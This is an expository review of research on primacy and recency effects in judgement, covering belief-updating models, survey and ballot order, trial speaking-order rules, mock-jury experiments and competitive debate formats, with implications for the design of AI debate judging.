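Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish people who update after every item from people who judge once, after hearing everything. Someone who waits until the end may take the first item as an anchor and make a single adjustment for all the rest. If the anchor is 0.8, the remaining evidence is worth 0.2, and the person moves 30% of the way from one to the other, the result is 0.62. If the order is reversed, so that the anchor is 0.2 and the rest is worth 0.8, the result is 0.38. Equal weighting would give 0.5 in both cases, so the first item has counted for too much, which is a primacy effect. Moving 70% of the way would produce recency instead.

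Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, summarise what the model leads one to expect:

| Task | Judgement after each item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex, such as a legal case | Recency | Recency |

The reasoning behind the bottom right cell is that combining many complicated items at the end overtaxes memory, so people update as they go, even when nobody asks them to, and give more weight to what they heard most recently. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected long series to favour primacy, because people tire and react less to each new item.

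Older research is consistent with the top row. *Number averaging behavior*, a paper on how people average series of numbers, describes primacy in impressions of personality as likely mainly when people respond only once, at the end. Other ways of asking produced recency or no order effect.

Later data disagree with the model in the complex case. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of evidence on each side. Those who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the incriminating evidence came last and 0.48 when the exonerating evidence did, a large recency effect. Those who read each side's evidence as a block showed no significant difference. The model predicts recency for both groups, and Qiao and Lagnado suggest that the second group may have been building a story. In a follow-up, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece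 and the second side's as a block, and the order effect was again not significant (61% against 55%). The difference was in the direction of recency, though, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect of that size. The people who read in blocks also gave an opinion halfway through, so they don't quite represent a judge who decides only once.

The people who judged the evidence piece by piece seemed to combine it reasonably well. Qiao and Lagnado also asked them how likely each piece would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, then used the answers to calculate what they should believe under Bayes' rule. The participants' stated beliefs were close to the calculated ones at every stage. If they updated correctly, the order probably mattered because a piece of evidence seemed stronger or weaker to them depending on what they had just read.

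Results from experiments on learning about causes depart from the simple version of the model in the other direction, toward primacy. In *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, Dennis and Ahn showed people a series of cases in which a possible cause and its effect were present or absent. Participants judged the cause to be stronger when the cases supporting it came before those suggesting that it prevented the effect. This could be due to the loss of sensitivity that Hogarth and Einhorn expected in long series, or the anchoring they expected with a single final judgement.

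Recency doesn't prove that the contrast effect is responsible, either. Trueblood and Busemeyer fit similar data with a model in which people take a new point of view for each kind of evidence and cannot hold all of these in mind together. A simpler explanation is that people give too little weight to what they already believe. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (2022) formalises this by letting people shrink their prior belief each time they see something new:

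new log-odds = ω₁ × old log-odds + ω₂ × strength of the new item.

If ω₁ is 0.8, the first of eight items ends up with 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the weight of the last. In the experiments, people watched coloured beads being drawn from a hidden box and guessed which box it was. Their final estimates were higher when the beads pointing to the right box came late in the sequence. In the formula, only discounting the past produces an order effect. Someone who overreacts to every item (ω₂ above 1) ends up with beliefs that are too extreme but shows no order effect, because the exaggeration applies equally to each item. The effect also appears in newer settings. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people gave disproportionate weight to the latest outcome.

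Asking people for a running opinion may change their final one. In earlier experiments by White and colleagues, people saw two unrelated items of opposite appeal, such as the faces of a trustworthy and an untrustworthy celebrity. They rated the second item more extremely if they had rated the first than if they had only looked at it. White and colleagues then found the same bias in four experiments with real opinion surveys of organisations. Asking a debate judge for a probability after every turn, to see which statements were persuasive, may therefore make the last statement more persuasive.

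### Options on a page and options read aloud

Surveys provide much larger samples. The researcher shows everyone the same answer options, reverses their order for a random part of the sample, and compares how often people choose each one. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, found that earlier results were largely inconsistent, with respondents favouring the first options in some studies and the last in others.

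Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, proposed that the direction of the effect depends on whether people see the options or hear them. Someone reading a card starts at the top and thinks hardest about the first few options, mostly looking for reasons to choose them. Many people then stop at the first acceptable answer, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the one before. Only the last is followed by a pause, so people think about that one. Krosnick and Alwin therefore predicted primacy when people read the options and recency when they hear them.

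They tested the first half of this with the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents looked at a card listing 13 qualities and picked the three most desirable in a child. About a third of them saw the list in reverse order.

| Quality | Share choosing it when near the top | Share choosing it when near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Has good manners (1st or 13th) | 26.4% | 10.1% |
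| Is honest (3rd or 11th) | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others (3rd or 11th) | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Is a good student (1st or 13th) | 16.4% | 6.5% |

Good manners ranked fifth in one version and eleventh in the other. Honesty was such a clear favourite that it ranked first in both, despite a 17-point swing. The order made almost no difference when respondents then picked the three least important qualities, perhaps because they now knew the list and had fewer options left. The primacy effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, which is consistent with satisficing. Assignment to the two versions wasn't fully random, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

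That result seems to contradict Wegener's finding that careful thinkers are the ones who show primacy. The two kinds of primacy probably have different causes. Someone who reads a long message carefully forms a firm opinion that the next message has to change, whereas a careless reader of a list stops before the end. A debate judge could show either kind, and the two need opposite remedies.

For options read aloud, the best evidence comes from Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*. They analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls between 1995 and 2000, each with two options and an average of 853 respondents. They found significant recency in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy in 1.8%. On average, 2.19 percentage points more people chose an option when it came last than when it came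 first, which gives the last option a win rate of about 51.1%.

The effect varied considerably around this average. Recency was stronger when the question was hard to understand, when the respondent had already answered many questions, when the options were full sentences instead of single words, and when the options weren't simple opposites, such as "trustworthy" and "dangerous". A question beginning "Which of the following" encourages people to wait for all of the options, so the last one is freshest in their memory when they answer. A question such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?" lets them form an opinion before they hear any options, and recency was less common with such questions. Patterns of pausing in recordings of the interviews help to explain the difference.

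These two studies support the contrast between written and spoken options only indirectly. One used 13 options on a card and the other used two options over the telephone, so the studies differed in the number of options as well as the medium. A long list gives people far more opportunity to stop before the end.

### Ballots

Voters read the names on a printed ballot, much as survey respondents read options on a card rather than hearing them by telephone, and the first name usually benefits. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio in 1992, where the order of names rotated between precincts. Order had a significant effect in 48% of the races, nearly always in favour of the first candidate, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The effect was larger when the ballot did not show parties and when the race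 had received little publicity.

California sets its ballot order by drawing the letters of the alphabet at random. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used this lottery to study statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, order significantly affected only minor-party candidates and nonpartisan offices. In primaries, where party labels cannot help voters choose, every kind of candidate gained from being listed first, and order may have changed the winner in 9% of races. The largest estimates come from Texas. In *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge* (2017), Darren Grant found that moving from last to first added nearly ten percentage points to a candidate's vote share in obscure contests in the 2014 primaries and runoffs, though not in a few prominent ones.

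Ballot order seems to matter most to voters who have little other information. This is worrying for debates on questions that the judge cannot settle independently. However, the debate itself gives the judge more information than a voter gets from a ballot that lists only names.

### From survey options to opposed cases

The sizes of these effects don't transfer directly to AI debate. A debate judge usually chooses between two answers, so the 17-point swings from a 13-item card are a poor guide. The two-point shift in the telephone polls came from questions with two options, but respondents heard them rather than read them. Someone reading a transcript can return to the first statement and finish considering each one before moving to the next. But debates share several features that enlarged recency on the telephone: full sentences, difficult material and a long wait before answering. Reading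 could also produce primacy if the judge decides early and skims the rest. The lean towards the first speaker in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is compatible with that.

A bigger difference is that debaters respond to each other, while survey options are fixed. Reversing "unemployment" and "crime" in a list changes only their positions, but reversing the speakers in a sequential debate changes the statements themselves. A reply can also make the judge think less of an argument they have already accepted. The belief-adjustment model has no term for this because it treats each item as a separate adjustment to the belief.

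The halfway example shows how much this could add. Suppose an opening statement still moves the judge halfway to its pole, but a reply moves the judge 60% of the way because its author knew what to attack. Pro-then-con now ends at 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 and con-then-pro ends at 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.70, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.40. No survey or ballot could have revealed the additional 0.15, which comes from the second speaker having seen the opening statement. An experimenter could measure the other 0.25 separately by swapping the display order of simultaneous statements.

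## Order of evidence and closing arguments in trials

In a criminal trial the two sides answer each other, and the law sets who speaks last. A US federal trial closes with the government's argument, then the defence's argument, then the government's rebuttal. *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has required this order since December 1975. German law gives the defendant the last word. If speaking last helps, it helps the prosecution in US federal trials and the defence in German ones.

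### What the rules allow

The committee that drafted Rule 29.1 wanted defendants to know what the prosecution had actually argued before they decided whether and how to reply. That is a good reason for the prosecution to go first, but it doesn't explain why the prosecution should speak again. Its second turn lets it respond to the defence and gives it the last word. AI researchers use the same order (ABA) when they have a solver speak, then a critic, then the solver again.

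American law limits what a prosecutor can save for rebuttal. In *United States v. Smith* (2020), the Fourth Circuit held that the government may not skip its first closing argument and keep its rebuttal. Rule 29.1 of the Tennessee Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the state to cover its whole theory of the case in its first closing.

In Germany, section 258 of the code of criminal procedure governs the end of the trial, including the defendant's right to the last word. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, explain that courts have extended this right to defence lawyers. If the prosecution responds to the defence's closing speech, the defence may speak again, and it can go back over all the evidence or even introduce more. The country's highest criminal court, the BGH (2009), said the purpose of the last word is to let defendants give their view immediately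 before the court deliberates. In August 2025 the BGH (2025) held that if a court reopens the hearing after the last word, even over a minor point, it must offer the defendant the last word again.

Austria has a similar rule. Under JUSLINE's *§ 255 StPO*, the prosecutor may reply to the defence, but the defence always gets the final speech. Switzerland also gives the accused the last word (Stoll, 2018), and Qiao and Lagnado cite a British rule that lets the defendant make final representations before the verdict.

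American states have not always followed the federal order. Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?*, lists three exceptions. Minnesota's statute once gave the defence the last argument in every criminal trial, though the legislature had given prosecutors a rebuttal by the time he wrote. Florida gave the last argument to defendants who offered no testimony except their own. In California, the defence argued last in the penalty phase, because neither side has the burden of proof there.

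### Burden of proof as a reason for an extra turn

The Californian exception follows from the usual justification for the prosecution's rebuttal, that whoever has to prove the case should speak last. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the defence need not prove anything, so the extra speech is meant to offset the prosecutor's heavier burden.

Mitchell reports a second justification for letting the prosecution speak last, from a 1958 article on the Minnesota rule by Kunkel and Geis. If the defence went last, nobody could repair the damage from misconduct in its closing speech. When the prosecution goes last, it can respond to defence misconduct in its rebuttal, and the defendant can appeal if the prosecution misbehaves there.

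Mitchell was a criminal defence lawyer before he became an academic, and he admits that he wants the last argument. His main objection is that the first justification, compensating the prosecution for its heavy burden, doesn't suit criminal trials. Convicting someone is supposed to be difficult in order to protect innocent defendants, and compensating the prosecution makes its burden lighter.

He also points out that the justification holds only if the last word is an advantage. A rebuttal that makes no difference to the verdict can hardly make up for a heavy burden of proof.

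Suppose jurors convict when they are at least 90% sure of guilt, which is odds of 9 to 1. If an unanswered rebuttal multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, they will convict on evidence that would otherwise have left them at 6 to 1, or 86%. The rebuttal has the same effect as lowering the standard of proof from 90% to 86%.

Courts have not been receptive to complaints that the prosecution's rebuttal is unfair. An American court dismissed one in 1823 without any analysis, and later courts were almost as brief. A California court reasoned that the two sides are already unequal because the constitution places the burden of proof on the prosecution, so fairness cannot require equal procedural rights. Mitchell would let the prosecution keep speaking first, since it has the burden, but would remove its rebuttal. In 2020 a member of the public sent Mitchell's article to the committee responsible for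 the federal rules and asked it to make that change. Qiao and Lagnado still described the three-speech order, in which the prosecution speaks both first and last, as the American practice in 2025.

When the judge in an AI debate picks the likelier of two answers, neither debater has a burden of proof, so that burden can't justify giving one of them an extra turn. The justification is stronger if one debater proposes a solution that the judge should reject unless convinced.

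### The Engel experiments

In 2017, Engel, Glöckner and Timme reported two online experiments on whether the difference between American and German law could affect verdicts. The paper's title recommends the German rule.

Participants decided whether an employee called Hans had stolen €5,200 from his company's safe. Only eight people could open the safe, and its clock showed that it was last opened at 19:14. A technician was "at least 99%" certain that he had seen Hans hurrying out of the office at about 19:15. In Hans's favour, a manager had seen him at a school event at 20:00, wearing different clothes, and the drive there took 45 to 50 minutes. Participants were instructed to convict only if the evidence left them firmly convinced. They could view each piece of evidence only once.

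In the first experiment, 221 participants read the evidence in one of two orders. One group read all the incriminating evidence before the exonerating evidence, and the other read the two kinds alternately, roughly one for one. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) gives conviction rates, taken from the published version, of 32% when the exonerating evidence came last and 40% with the balanced order. That difference was not statistically significant, but participants' estimates of the probability that Hans was guilty did differ significantly. Among those who had not given an opinion halfway through, the average estimate was about 52% with the exonerating evidence last and 64% with the balanced order.

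The second experiment, with 332 participants, added the reverse order, in which the incriminating evidence came last. In both experiments, about half the participants also gave a non-binding verdict halfway through. The table shows the researchers' modelled results for the second experiment, except for the final column, which is derived from their regression coefficients.

| Evidence that came last | Leaned towards guilty at halfway | Final estimate of guilt | Convicted | Convicted, among people not asked at halfway |
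|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerating | 61% | 53% | 33% | 28% |
| Both kinds, alternating | 27% | 60% | 45% | 41% |
| Incriminating | 12% | 64% | 58% | 55% |

The evidence for a difference between the top and bottom rows is strong (p = 0.0002 for verdicts, with all participants included). The evidence is weaker for the comparisons with the balanced order (p = 0.07 and p = 0.03).

By these figures, the side whose evidence came last won 58% of the time if it was the prosecution and 67% if it was the defence, or about 63% on average. That is far more than the 51% for the last option in the telephone polls. The advantage is close in size to the one in the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, but there it went to the first speaker.

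The halfway verdict did not strengthen primacy, although Engel and colleagues had expected it to do so by committing people to an early view. People who had seen only incriminating evidence by then were five times as likely to lean towards guilt as people who had seen only exonerating evidence, yet they ended up with the lower estimate. Engel and colleagues describe this as people correcting for a one-sided start, and find it reassuring. But a perfect correction would have brought all three groups to the same final estimate. Instead, the groups overcorrected and reversed order, as the belief-adjustment model would predict for strong conflicting evidence.

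The experiment also does not show that the defence's last word made verdicts more accurate. The researchers chose a version of the case in which the evidence made Hans more than 99.9% likely to be guilty, according to an earlier calculation. If that calculation is right, convicting was the correct answer and hearing the defence last made people less accurate. The argument for the German rule is instead that a legal system may accept some loss of accuracy to avoid false convictions if it treats them as much worse than false acquittals.

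*Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020), the version published in a psychology journal, uses the same two samples but puts more emphasis on theory. Before participants knew about the case, they rated how convincing each kind of evidence was in everyday situations, such as someone leaving flowers on a colleague's desk. When they rated it again after their verdict, their ratings had shifted towards the side they had chosen, by 4–5% of the rating scale. The shift was no larger in one order than in another and did not explain the recency effect, although theories of how people build a coherent view of a case typically predict that it will favour whatever they hear first.

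These experiments tested the order of evidence and included no closing speeches. The closest thing to advocacy was a line or two after each item of evidence, in which the prosecution or defence argued for its significance. Engel and colleagues suspect that lawyers' interpretations of the evidence would add to the bias, but acknowledge that a long trial could eliminate it.

### Why mock-trial experiments disagree

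Experiments since 1968 have mostly, but not always, found a recency effect, in which jurors are influenced more by what they hear last. Differences in the experiments' designs explain some of the disagreement. Lawyers once expected primacy, in which jurors are influenced more by what they hear first. According to Stetson University, the legal scholar Robert Lawson reviewed the research in 1968 and concluded that one could predict with fair confidence that primacy influences jurors.

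Stone (1969) found a clear primacy effect. His mock jurors read one side's case and marked a tentative verdict, did the same for the other side, and then heard a forceful speech by the prosecution. The order was either prosecution, defence, prosecution or defence, prosecution, prosecution. Because the prosecution always spoke last, the experiment compared going first with going second but could not show what happens when the defence has the last word. The first sequence is also the order of closing speeches in an American trial.

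In 1972 Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli varied which side went first and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. They found significant recency effects in three of the four conditions. Thibaut and Walker later argued that recency is pervasive in criminal trials. Pennington (not the Pennington who developed the story model with Hastie) objected in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982) that earlier experiments had not followed courtroom procedure. When he kept the structure of a trial and varied the order of witnesses and their testimony, he found primacy effects. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first and began with their most incriminating testimony.

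Pennington's result doesn't necessarily contradict the others. A prosecutor who puts the best witness first still goes before the defence, so the order within one side's case is separate from which side goes last. An advocate might do best to open with the strongest point and speak second. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Costabile and Klein (2005) found a recency effect when they moved a single piece of incriminating evidence. Mock jurors convicted more often when they heard it from the last witness than from the first, even when it was inadmissible. Costabile and Klein thought jurors' memory of the evidence might be partly responsible.

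Recency also depends on how often people give an opinion. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) asked some participants for a probability of guilt after each new piece of evidence and others only at the end. Those who answered after each piece always showed recency, while those who answered at the end showed it only if they had also received background information. Qiao and Lagnado found significant recency only in people who judged piece by piece, not in those who read each side's evidence as a block. The effect was large enough to change verdicts as well as estimates.

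Even the people who read the evidence in blocks showed a slight recency effect. Those who read the defence's evidence second put the probability of guilt at 50%, although their own ratings of the evidence implied 63%, so they gave the defence's case more weight than their ratings justified. People who read the prosecution's evidence second showed no such discrepancy. The discrepancy may arise partly because it is hard to rate four pieces of evidence together.

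Recency does not require asking people for their opinion at each step, though. In the second Engel experiment, conviction rates differed between the two extreme orders by 27 percentage points among people who gave only a final verdict and by 25 among those who also gave one halfway. Those participants saw the evidence one item at a time and could not look back, whereas Qiao and Lagnado's block readers saw a whole side's evidence at once. Perhaps seeing items one by one is enough to make people update as they go, even when nobody asks for their opinion. None of these experiments varied the way evidence was presented separately from whether people were asked for opinions along the way.

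The choice of measure can also hide an effect. In *Law and order effects* (2022), Maegherman and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case with the evidence in various orders. The students thought the suspect more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came late, but conviction rates didn't change. In the second Engel experiment, convictions moved more than estimates did, by 25 points compared with 11. A verdict changes only if the estimate crosses the person's threshold for conviction, so the effect on verdicts depends on how many people are close to that threshold as well as how far their beliefs shift. The same applies to AI debates in which a judge only names a winner.

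The strength of the two cases also matters. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) paired a strong prosecution case with a weak defence and found hardly any order effect. The average probability of guilt was 0.72 when the defence came last and 0.75 when the prosecution did.

### Judges and lawyers show recency too

Most of these participants were students or other members of the public. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) studied 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Each participant rated the suspect's guilt in six summaries of real criminal cases. One half of each summary was incriminating and the other half exonerating.

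There was a clear recency effect overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of guilt were higher when the incriminating half came last, by the following amounts:

| Group | Difference between the two orders |
|---|---|
| People without legal training | 0.21 |
| Judges | 0.14 |
| Prosecutors | 0.12 |
| Defence lawyers | 0.08 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so Wojciechowski and colleagues found no evidence that training protects people from the bias. But the groups were small, and lay participants showed the largest effect of the four groups. The data are compatible with legal experience reducing the bias by a third or more, but less so with experience removing it.

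Asking for a rating after the first half increased the recency effect by making the final ratings more extreme in the direction of the second half. This matches what White and colleagues found in other settings but conflicts with the Engel experiments, where a halfway verdict did not change the order effect. The Polish participants gave a rating from 1 to 10, while the German ones chose between guilty and not guilty, which might explain the conflicting results.

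In one respect, the Polish experiment is closer to an AI debate than the German one. Participants had the cases on paper at home and could reread the first half whenever they liked, yet they still gave the second half more weight. Nobody could check that they had read the halves in the right order, but psychology students under supervision later showed the same recency effect. The experiment's other limitations are that the professionals came from the first author's network and that real cases rarely divide so neatly into two opposed halves.

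### Closing speeches on their own

Very few experiments have varied only the closing speeches. Mitchell found two, both from the late 1960s, one by Wallace and Wilson and the other by Zdep and Wilson. Participants read a prosecution speech and a defence speech of equal length and strength, in one order or the other. The side that came second had the advantage. Wallace and Wilson reported this recency effect in all ten of their comparisons.

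Mitchell wanted this result to settle the matter but decided that it didn't. The readers knew only what the speeches told them about the case, so the speeches also served as the evidence, but real jurors have already heard the witnesses when closing arguments begin. The experiments also compared two full speeches, whereas a rebuttal is a short third speech after both sides have made their case.

The first objection is much less serious for AI debate, where the judge often knows little about the question beyond what the debaters write, much like the readers in the 1960s. The second objection still applies to any design that gives one debater a short reply at the end. To measure the effect of a rebuttal, an experiment would have to give two groups the same trial and show the third speech to only one of them. Mitchell found no experiment that did this, and none of the later ones described here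 did it either. Stone included a final prosecution speech, but all the participants heard it.

In an experiment that Mitchell describes, Bailenson and Rips had people read ordinary arguments between two speakers and asked which speaker had more work to do to prove their case. Readers put more of this burden on whoever had spoken first. The burden became lighter when the first speaker also got the final turn and used it to challenge the other side's evidence, for instance by asking what supported it. A final turn without such a challenge did not lighten it. Bailenson and Rips suggested that the challenge worked because the second speaker had no chance to answer it. Mitchell was unsure whether readers had shifted the burden to the other side or simply felt that the first speaker had now met it.

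Mitchell's example shows how a challenge could matter in court when the other side has no chance to answer it. A man stopped for driving with a revoked licence is on trial for hitting a police officer. His lawyer argues that nobody would commit a serious crime to escape a minor charge. The prosecutor replies in rebuttal that people do stupid things every day and that the law doesn't require proof of a motive. The defence has a good answer but no turn left to give it: an explanation with no evidence behind it should not remove a reasonable doubt, because accepting it means assuming that the man is guilty.

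Mitchell advises defence lawyers to predict the rebuttal and answer it in advance. This takes up part of their only speech, and they may guess wrong. Many lawyers instead ask jurors to imagine what the defence would say in reply. Mitchell doubts that this does more than make the lawyer feel better.

The effect of a speech can also depend on whether it addresses the other side's evidence. In 1962 Insko gave mock jurors statements that either covered only one side's evidence or also discussed and dismissed the other side's. The second statement had the advantage when it addressed the opposing evidence and the first did not. But if jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, a first statement that addressed the opposing evidence could beat a second one that didn't. Answering the other side, which is easier after hearing it, therefore seems to explain Insko's results better than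 position alone.

Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) showed mock jurors an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation of it either before or after. Jurors who enjoy effortful thinking were influenced more by an explanation that came first, and those who don't were influenced more by one that came afterwards. This agrees with Wegener's finding that careful thought is associated with primacy. The same speech in the same position could therefore help with one judge and not with another.

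### What deliberation does to the effect

Jurors discuss a case before they decide, while the participants in most of these experiments judged alone. Mitchell found little evidence on the effect of deliberation, and it is mixed. A 1984 review by Davis concluded that order effects from testimony persist after group discussion but do not grow. Bettyruth Walter, who studied closing speeches and asked jurors about them, reported that the speeches had the most impact immediately afterwards and that this faded as jurors discussed the case.

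Both findings could be right, because Davis's concerns testimony and Walter's concerns speeches. Deliberating jurors have more reason to go back over the testimony than to repeat what a lawyer said about it. Delay may also explain part of Walter's finding, since recency effects tend to fade when people wait before judging. Neither source shows whether discussion makes a verdict less dependent on who spoke last.

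### When the last speaker follows the first speaker's number

Speaking last has a different problem at sentencing in German courts, where the prosecutor proposes a punishment first and the defence replies with its own proposal. In *The Last Word in Court* (2005), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that defence lawyers' proposals moved towards the prosecutor's number. This effect, called anchoring, influences the defence lawyer first and then the judge.

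This could cancel the benefit of going last. In a hypothetical case, a defence lawyer who would have asked for 12 months asks for 20 after hearing the prosecutor demand 36. A judge who splits the difference now arrives at 28 months instead of 24. To reach 24 months, the judge would have to give the defence's figure three times the weight of the prosecutor's.

Hearing the opponent first normally helps a speaker by showing what to attack, but in this case it also changed what the speaker asked for. The anchoring result concerns the length of a criminal sentence, and a debater defending a fixed answer has no number to adjust. However, the second debater can still adopt the first debater's figures or idea of what the dispute is about. Both sides could avoid this by writing down their proposals before hearing each other's, as debaters with simultaneous turns do when they state their answers.

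## Speaking order in competitive and online debating

Competitive debating fixes the order of speeches as strictly as courts do, but most formats compensate the side that doesn't speak last. The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) runs high school competitions in the United States, and its *High School Unified Manual* (2025) gives the order for three formats. The world university championship uses a fourth, British Parliamentary, which puts four teams in one debate. *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists the speeches in that format.

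| Format | Speeches in order, with minutes | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Aff 8, Neg 8, Aff 8, Neg 8, Neg 5, Aff 5, Neg 5, Aff 5 | Affirmative |
| Lincoln-Douglas | Aff 6, Neg 7, Aff 4, Neg 6, Aff 3 | Affirmative |
| Public Forum | A 4, B 4, A 4, B 4, A 3, B 3, A 2, B 2 | Team B |
| British Parliamentary | OG 7, OO 7, OG 7, OO 7, CG 7, CO 7, CG 7, CO 7 | Closing opposition |

The affirmative (Aff) argues for the topic and the negative (Neg) against it. In British Parliamentary, the opening and closing government teams (OG and CG) support the motion, and the opening and closing opposition teams (OO and CO) oppose it. The table leaves out the questioning periods between speeches. In each format, every team speaks for the same total time.

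In policy debate the affirmative speaks first and last, like the prosecution in an American closing argument. The negative gets two speeches in a row, separated by three minutes of questions, and the affirmative then has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument. Lincoln-Douglas, which has one debater on each side, makes a similar trade. The affirmative also opens and closes, but it has four minutes to answer a seven-minute speech, and its closing speech is half as long as the negative speech before it. In Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012), the debate coach Aarron Schurevich describes this as an attempt to balance the two debaters' advantages, and leaves open whether it succeeds.

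In British Parliamentary debate, the closing opposition speaks last. By then the opening teams have had the first choice of arguments, and the closing teams are supposed to add further analysis to their side's case. Opponents can still respond during the last speech by offering a point of information, an interjection of up to 15 seconds, but the speaker may refuse it.

### The coin toss in Public Forum

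Public Forum is the only one of the four formats in which either side may speak last. Before each debate the teams toss a coin. The winner chooses either a side or a speaking position, and the loser makes the other choice. In an example from the NSDA's *Competition Events Guide* (2017), Jonesville wins the toss and chooses to argue against the topic. Smithtown then chooses to speak second, so Jonesville opens the debate with the case against.

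Many debaters want to speak second. Arbeeny, a university debater, advises teams to do so almost every time, for several reasons besides the last word. While the second team's first speaker reads out its prepared case, their partner has four minutes to write a reply to the opponents. The second team can also use the opponents' preparation time to plan, because it always has another speech to come. Its summary speech is easier too, since the first team has just narrowed the debate to a few issues. Arbeeny wrote this when summaries lasted two minutes, and they now last three, which gives both teams more room.

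Schurevich thinks speaking second is overrated. The first team's rebuttal has four minutes to attack a four-minute case. Schurevich argues that the second team's rebuttal should have to answer both the first team's case and the first team's rebuttal, which is eight minutes of material in the same four minutes. But this burden offsets the advantage of the last word only if judges treat whatever the second team leaves unanswered as conceded. Public Forum judges are often parents, school staff or bus drivers, and many of them don't enforce that rule. Arbeeny replies, in effect, that speaking second is still better in front of judges who do.

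Both are opinions from experience. Nobody appears to have published Public Forum win rates by speaking position, which would be useful because no other major format lets side and order vary separately. The toss would complicate the analysis, though. Suppose the pro side of a motion would win 60% of debates if order made no difference, and speaking second adds 5 percentage points. The winner of the toss chooses the pro side, and the loser, left with the con side, chooses to speak second. Pro then wins 55% of the time and second speakers win 45%. A researcher who counted only second speakers' wins would wrongly conclude that speaking second lowers a team's chances.

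Comparing pro teams that spoke first with pro teams that spoke second on the same motion would avoid this mistake, if there were enough of both. But stronger teams might still choose differently from weaker ones after the random coin toss, so a clean test would need organisers to assign both side and order by lot. That would mean giving up an established custom. At WIAA, a high school activities association, Public Forum teams toss a coin even in knockout rounds, where Lincoln-Douglas and policy teams that have already met switch sides.

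### What tournament results show

British Parliamentary has better data. The 2023 World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) had nine preliminary rounds of 64 debates each, and WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023) gives each position's average points per round. A team earns one point for every team it beats, so the average across all positions is 1.5. The table combines all 576 debates and adds the winners of 22 knockout debates that Liang and colleagues transcribed from this and similar competitions. In 16 of the 22, two teams won and advanced to the next round.

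| Position, in speaking order | Average points, 576 debates | Share of the other teams beaten | Wins in 22 knockout debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening government | 1.48 | 49% | 8 |
| Opening opposition | 1.75 | 58% | 16 |
| Closing government | 1.32 | 44% | 8 |
| Closing opposition | 1.45 | 48% | 6 |

The team that spoke last did slightly worse than average in the preliminary rounds, by a margin small enough to be chance, and won least often in the knockouts. The opening opposition had the best score in six of the nine rounds, and the team that spoke last never did.

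The opposition teams averaged 1.60 points and the government teams 1.40. This could be an advantage of replying, since each opposition team speaks after the government team in its half of the debate, but it could just as well mean that the opposition had the easier side of these motions. The government averaged 1.08 points on whether Taiwan should seek friendlier ties with China, and 1.63 on whether it is better for people to see the quality of art as subjective. The speaking order was the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference, most plausibly the motion.

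It is better to compare the two teams on the same side, since the balance of the motion should affect both roughly equally. The opening opposition outscored the closing opposition in eight of the nine rounds, by 0.30 points on average, and the opening government outscored the closing government by 0.16. Speaking later was therefore a disadvantage overall. Having the last word may still help, but closing teams also have to find something new to say after their own side has used the obvious arguments. In this format, that difficulty seems to outweigh any benefit of speaking last.

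Tournament organisers usually treat a lopsided result as a fault in the motion. The tournament software Tabbycat runs a statistical test that grades a motion by how unlikely its split of wins would be if the motion were fair (*Standings Rules*). At the world championship for schools, WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025) show the proposing side losing 10–18 on whether Panama should replace the US dollar and winning 19–10 on whether celebrity feuds get too much attention. If each side always speaks in the same position, a test like this cannot separate the advantage of an easier side from the advantage of a better speaking position. With fewer than 30 debates per motion, it will also detect only large differences.

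Differences in team strength affect these averages less if positions are random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Online Appendix for “Self-Persuasion”*, studied international competitions where organisers assigned sides at random in each round, so strong teams were no more likely to get the good positions. Pairing rules can also affect results, though more subtly. Many tournaments pair opponents at random at first and then match teams with similar records. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* found that, across 89 tournaments, men's win rate was 5.7 percentage points above women's in the first two rounds, and the gap was about half as large once organisers matched debaters by record.

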